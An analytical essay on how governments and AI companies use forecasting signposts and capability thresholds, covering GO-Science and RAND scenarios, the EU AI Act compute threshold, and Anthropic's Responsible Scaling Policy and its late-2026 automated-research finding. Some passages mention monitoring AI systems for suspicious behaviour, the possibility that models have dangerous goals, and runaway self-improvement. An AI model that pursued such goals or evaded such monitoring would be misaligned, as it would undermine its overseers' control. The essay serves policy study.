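| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI sells worldwide because it is cheap and capable | DeepSeek's model came out in January, and China went on to lead in open models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in model architecture eases fears that progress is reaching a limit | Large gains came from training models to reason, without a new architecture |
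| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI | Leading developers moved to general-purpose agents |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts supplies of advanced chips | No such cut |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee in an "AI bust", causing a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200 percent |

The bust is the best of the five signposts because it would have been much more likely if AI was disappointing people than if it was advancing rapidly. Its absence should have lowered an official's confidence in the AI Disappoints scenario. DeepSeek's success is harder to interpret because it was evidence for two scenarios. It matches the "Wild West" turning point, but Unpredictable Advanced AI also had a turning point in which open developers succeeded with less computing power.

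GO-Science doesn't return to these turning points when it explains its method or lists what changed. It cites DeepSeek as a reason for the update, but turned the "Wild West" into a scenario of slow progress. The 2026 edition also keeps the market crash but changes its date, with a correction in 2028 in both slow scenarios. Tetlock's experts often said that a failed prediction was only early. GO-Science isn't predicting a crash, but a reader can't tell whether it treated a year without one as evidence.

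### What the second edition asks of its readers

The 2026 scenarios include an outlook to 2040 in place of the turning points in the earlier ones. GO-Science leaves departments to choose their own signposts, telling them to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure.

The text contains a few capability levels that a department could use. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 can do software work that takes a person days. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it can complete tasks that take a month or longer. In METR's November measurements, the time horizon was already about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in June 2027, after two more doublings. The annex uses an older doubling time of seven months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that rate would put the working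 month at about April 2028.

So the slow scenarios may need revising before 2030. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, but METR's time horizon had reached days by the end of 2026. If METR's tasks are a fair guide, the slowdown would have to start almost at once for the scenario to hold. But GO-Science reasonably warns that these tasks are tidy and easy to check, and that the horizon doesn't measure messier work or adoption. It also expects AI in Slow Burn to be more reliable than in 2026, while METR's horizon is based on a success rate of only 50%.

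There is little evidence that the scenarios have influenced decisions. GO-Science says departments across government have used them to test policies. Its one detailed case is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the five and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The department kept only the scenarios in which AI becomes highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use such AI. That choice is sensible for finding where services might fail under pressure, but it meant the department didn't test what would happen if hospitals reorganised around AI that then improved slowly. The case study doesn't name a budget, rule or strategy that the department changed as a result.

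### RAND's table

Sarma and colleagues did choose indicators. They tied each one to a question on which forecasters disagree:

| What to watch | Their assessment in early 2026 | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Well below experts on the hardest tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 | Can current methods produce general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Tools reportedly make researchers much more productive; people still set the direction | Could AI speed up its own development? |
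| Economic value | Some workers gain; national statistics show nothing yet | How fast do new abilities spread? |
| Spending on computing power | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Does adding computing power still work? |
| Abilities that matter for national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Is AI moving from knowledge to action? |

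The table's first row was doubtful from the start. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised patterns don't help. When François Chollet and colleagues introduced it in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In the chapter before the table, Sarma and colleagues report that by 20 February 2026 a Google model had scored roughly 85 percent and an Anthropic model roughly 70 percent. Scores on FrontierMath, which the row also names, later rose far above Todd's forecast.

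Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the study's prose and that early drafts sometimes contained outdated information, so the assessment may come from an older draft. The last row has a similar problem. GO-Science notes that in 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

An official who saw those ARC-AGI-2 scores should have become more confident that current methods can produce general reasoning. How much more is unclear, because Sarma and colleagues gave no threshold and had already written that high scores might reflect better reasoning or just better ways of handling this type of puzzle. Suppose the chance of a score of 85 percent by February 2026 was 60 percent if current methods were sufficient and 40 percent if they weren't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, which would raise an official's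 confidence from 50 percent to 60 percent.

### Two triggers and a warning against tripwires

Sarma and colleagues also propose two triggers for governments to revise scenarios in which advanced AI is still far away. The first is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Whether either has happened depends on definitions they don't give. GO-Science cites *MirrorCode*, an Epoch AI study from April 2026, as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. If doing some of these tasks is enough, the software trigger was met within about two months of RAND's figures. If the trigger requires success at least half the time on METR's tasks, AI was still one doubling short of two-week tasks in November.

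The research trigger is vaguer. Anthropic's model was writing 80 percent of merged code by May, which is well over half if the measure is code, but the company's own automation chart still showed zero at the highest level. A government that wanted to use this trigger would have to decide before seeing the results whether to count code, tasks or researchers' hours.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their table as a set of "trip wires" that set off policies automatically. AI had already passed professional exams, beaten tests meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but "policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what they mean when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They want the indicators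 to give officials a common vocabulary and a routine for assessment.

The warning is compatible with the two triggers, because they require officials to rethink their assumptions but don't prescribe a policy. But the history is weak evidence against automatic triggers. No government had promised to act when AI passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction afterwards doesn't show that such a promise would have failed.

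The more useful advice is to match the indicator to the policy. Security measures should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous ability, since waiting until the model is on sale may be too late. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses show up in the data, if governments have already built the systems to deliver it, which takes years. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts.

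### A threshold in European law

The EU AI Act contains the kind of automatic trigger that Sarma and colleagues are wary of. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, test it (including with simulated attacks), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

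A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the model that surprised Western companies in January 2025, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so the rule's presumption does not apply to one of the most important models of that winter.

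The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and change the threshold without a new law. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous, but has to convince the Commission.

The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to count the computing used to train a model. Developers should estimate the total before training starts, and must usually include the computing used to generate artificial training data. Most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but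 the legal duties apply to both.

The computing threshold is nearly useless for telling scenarios apart, because companies were going to train larger models in almost any of them. It has a clear advantage over RAND's as a trigger, because a developer knows how much computing it has used and the duties can begin without agreement on what that number means for the future of AI. It is also easier to commit in advance to testing and reporting than to a ban.

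The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes outdated. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, or about a hundredfold in three years. A threshold that once covered only a handful of the most advanced models will cover many ordinary ones unless the Commission raises it.

### Deadlines without indicators

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The first deadlines for carrying out the commitments fall in December.

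A deadline has an advantage over every indicator in RAND's table because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But it doesn't depend on what a company's models can do, so it wouldn't come sooner if one of them suddenly became dangerous.

Industry requests are a more likely cause of the accord than any measurement. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Pew Research Center surveys have also repeatedly found more Americans concerned than excited about AI. The timing doesn't prove that the requests or public opinion influenced the White House.

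British officials also seem to expect governments to respond to harm rather than to indicators. In Augmented Growth, the 2026 GO-Science scenario with the most international cooperation, countries agree on safety standards only after dangerous incidents.

The same document does cite one threshold that someone had declared in advance. GO-Science writes that AI systems crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025 and that advances like these had changed assessments of risk. Its source is Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of stricter protections for a new model under the company's own safety policy. But Anthropic introduced those protections as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

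## Capability thresholds at AI companies

Anthropic introduced those protections under a rule it had written in September 2023, when it had no model that the rule might apply to. The rule is a trigger because it is an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company will put specified safeguards in place. Anthropic calls its set of such rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks.

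When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted the thresholds to force its own staff to finish safeguards before training or launching a new model. It had also wanted a crossed threshold to serve as evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act. The same threshold can be much better as a trigger for staff than as a signpost for outsiders, or the reverse.

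### From a test to a decision

In early 2025 the threshold that mattered most concerned biological and chemical weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. The rule then worked in four steps:

1. Researchers tested a model thoroughly once it had four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of later improvements.
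2. They had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough from the threshold.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.
4. If it wasn't, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, it also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stricter still. It could then release the model.

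The second step requires safeguards as soon as nobody can rule out that a model is dangerous, even if nobody has shown that it is. As with Shell's preparations for an oil crisis, this makes sense if missing a danger is far worse than taking needless precautions. If it is 20 times as bad, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent.

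The same feature makes the trigger a poor signpost. An outsider who hears that the company has applied its safeguards learns only that the company put the chance of danger above some low level, and its estimate could be 6 percent or 90 percent.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic had not shown that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

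Anthropic was still in this position nine months later. Its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, since someone who can answer questions about a virus may still fail to grow one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

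Anthropic put the safeguards in place. Automated filters screened what users typed and what the model wrote, and only trusted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the filters and tightened its defences against theft of the model. It says the policy made it develop better filters and that the cost was reasonable.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High. The company added monitors that checked conversations about biology and could block a reply.

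Both companies therefore updated their policies without concluding that a model had crossed the threshold, which is how a precautionary trigger should work. But this did little to persuade anyone else, and Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty made a weak case for the rest of the industry to act. Anthropic also found that government action on safety did not follow naturally as AI crossed thresholds, which matches what Sarma and colleagues observed about exams and benchmarks.

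### How the promises changed

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a log of changes since 2023. The table gives the most important ones, with the company's reasons.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help prompts more testing, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 |
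| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months of improvements instead of every three | Teams were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
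| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from many users getting past the filters |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | The research threshold requires overall progress to speed up | The earlier wording didn't capture runaway progress |

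Some of these changes are ordinary repairs. A company that learns a test is badly designed should replace it, and the 2024 version added a threshold as well as relaxing one. The May 2025 change is harder to defend. It took effect on 14 May, about a week before Anthropic first applied ASL-3. The reasoning behind it is sound but doesn't depend on anything Anthropic discovered that month, so the approaching deadline may have prompted the change.

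The largest change was to the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

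Anthropic said it dropped this because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the American government had come to favour growth over safety, and no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place. For example, RAND researchers had judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

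The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks making the specific commitments was a mistake, though he wasn't at Anthropic at the time. Other critics recall employees assuring them that the policy was binding.

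The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when rivals won't pause, since otherwise it is easy to keep. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and expected more, yet it withdrew the promise because rivals might not pause. It did so openly, before reaching a level at which it would have had to pause, and this was better than quietly reinterpreting the thresholds when the time came. But anyone who had relied on the promise to forecast what Anthropic would do under pressure should have updated a good deal.

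OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is what most people worry about. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might choose to pause in other cases.

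The rewrite also added some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, its safeguards and the remaining danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power over the board, must also approve the report.

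### A threshold for faster research

The threshold for automated research was the next to come under pressure. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company can reach it in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that:

- the rate is double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without such help
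- automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power
- the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even faster progress

The July change matters if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose the pace would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it at its old rate. AI has then doubled the pace, but the company has not reached the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic intends this threshold to mark the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

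Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one, for a combined gain of 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows threefold, methods must improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate.

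Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra thinks the speed-up of researchers' work at Anthropic may now have to be about tenfold. Staff there informally report about twelvefold, though METR's research gives good reason to distrust such reports.

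### What METR said about the risk reports

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on this threshold before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Those claims rested partly on a survey of how staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

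The next report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible".

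METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

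METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe them. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible for an estimate of 1.97, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2 percent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 shouldn't affect any decision.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts so much, drew on much wider access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

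The main measurement came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a probability distribution, the true figure has a roughly even chance of being above 2. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

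Published benchmark scores therefore show a clear speed-up, but don't show that Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly 2. It is even harder to tell the cause from these scores, because METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted. On the policy's last condition, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

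Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version of the report. The day after the report came out, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's own announcement came in an unusual place. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in a filing with the American securities regulator, known as an S-1. Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph:

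- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to notice one in time before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

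The day before the last version, Anthropic published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. This assessment is compatible with the filing because it covers only one model, while the filing is about where the company's research is going.

Between August and November, Anthropic went from saying it was below the threshold to saying it had met it. This was a belief update, but its cause is hard to establish. It came five days after METR published its assessment, which Anthropic had seen earlier in order to redact it. But Anthropic had already said on 2 November that it might soon cross the threshold, and it cited its own expectations, not METR's findings.

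A good argument for acting on expectations is that benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. The Thames planners also act on projections, but they publish theirs. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, and the filing omits which models the company means, how much faster it expects progress to become, and when. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's conclusion.

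### What followed from crossing it

The policy did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under its plan for this threshold, the company will:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
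- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert body

Most of these were already among the goals that Anthropic announced in February. The firmest new duty applies when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge it. Anthropic must then show the full report to outside reviewers, who publish their opinion. Before the crossing, Anthropic ran such reviews only as pilots.

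The recommendations for the industry go much further. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic had not promised to meet this standard unilaterally.

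On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold, although an if-then commitment is supposed to settle them beforehand. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current, so crossing the threshold had not yet led to new rules.

### The six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

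On 30 November, Anthropic went somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay to the company's next model. A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. The company therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

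The research threshold may have led to the delay. The delay became public less than three weeks after Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and it serves two of the aims in the policy's plan, better security and better alignment. It also applies to a future model, and Anthropic had based its finding on what it expected from future models.

The evidence for a discretionary decision is stronger. In the passage on the delay, Amodei names no threshold. He says that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Under its policy, Anthropic commits to a delay only when it has a clear lead or when every serious competitor is demonstrably safe. Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition almost certainly didn't hold, and nobody has shown that the second did. He had also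 been arguing for a slower pace since September, before the company said it had met any threshold.

The same beliefs about faster progress probably led to both the finding and the delay. Anthropic could have made the same decision, for the same stated reasons, without ever writing the threshold. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic updated its policy, but not that the threshold caused the update.

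### How much the delay changes

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both claims can be true because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late, while its researchers keep improving methods that they can use when training starts.

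The group expects a waiting period to have a larger effect than a single late start, because the wait applies again with each new model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI able to take over AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

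These estimates deserve some caution. The group's August model had implied that the speed-up METR later reported was very unlikely, and Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The group also favours a full pause, so a small estimate suits its argument. Still, the explanation for the small effect is convincing, and the estimate would have to be ten times too low before the delay gained even a month. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other steps. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

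### Objections from both sides

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on pace. Amodei considers stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits.

Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause, followed by an international agreement. He also doubts that thresholds are the right tool. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects disputes over every decision, because the science of assessing risk is immature. The AI Futures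 Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap, like the threshold in European law, is easier to check than a model's abilities.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the opposite direction. Axios reported in December that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping rules for their own benefit. The charge has some force because Anthropic already writes risk reports and has outside evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a newcomer. The charge fits the six-week delay less well, because the delay slows Anthropic and imposes nothing on its rivals.

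Sacks's objection is about who would gain from a law, not about METR's measurements. But it helps explain why a company's thresholds persuade so few people outside it. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of wanting protection from competitors would expect it to warn about AI whether or not the danger was real, so for them its warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR's findings are harder to dismiss this way, although Anthropic controlled which of them the public could read.

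A published standard would have made the delay easier to judge. Amodei says that security and alignment were not good enough in November for the next generation of models, but his explanation of the delay includes no measurement that would show when they become good enough. If training begins in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met its higher standard or just waited six weeks.
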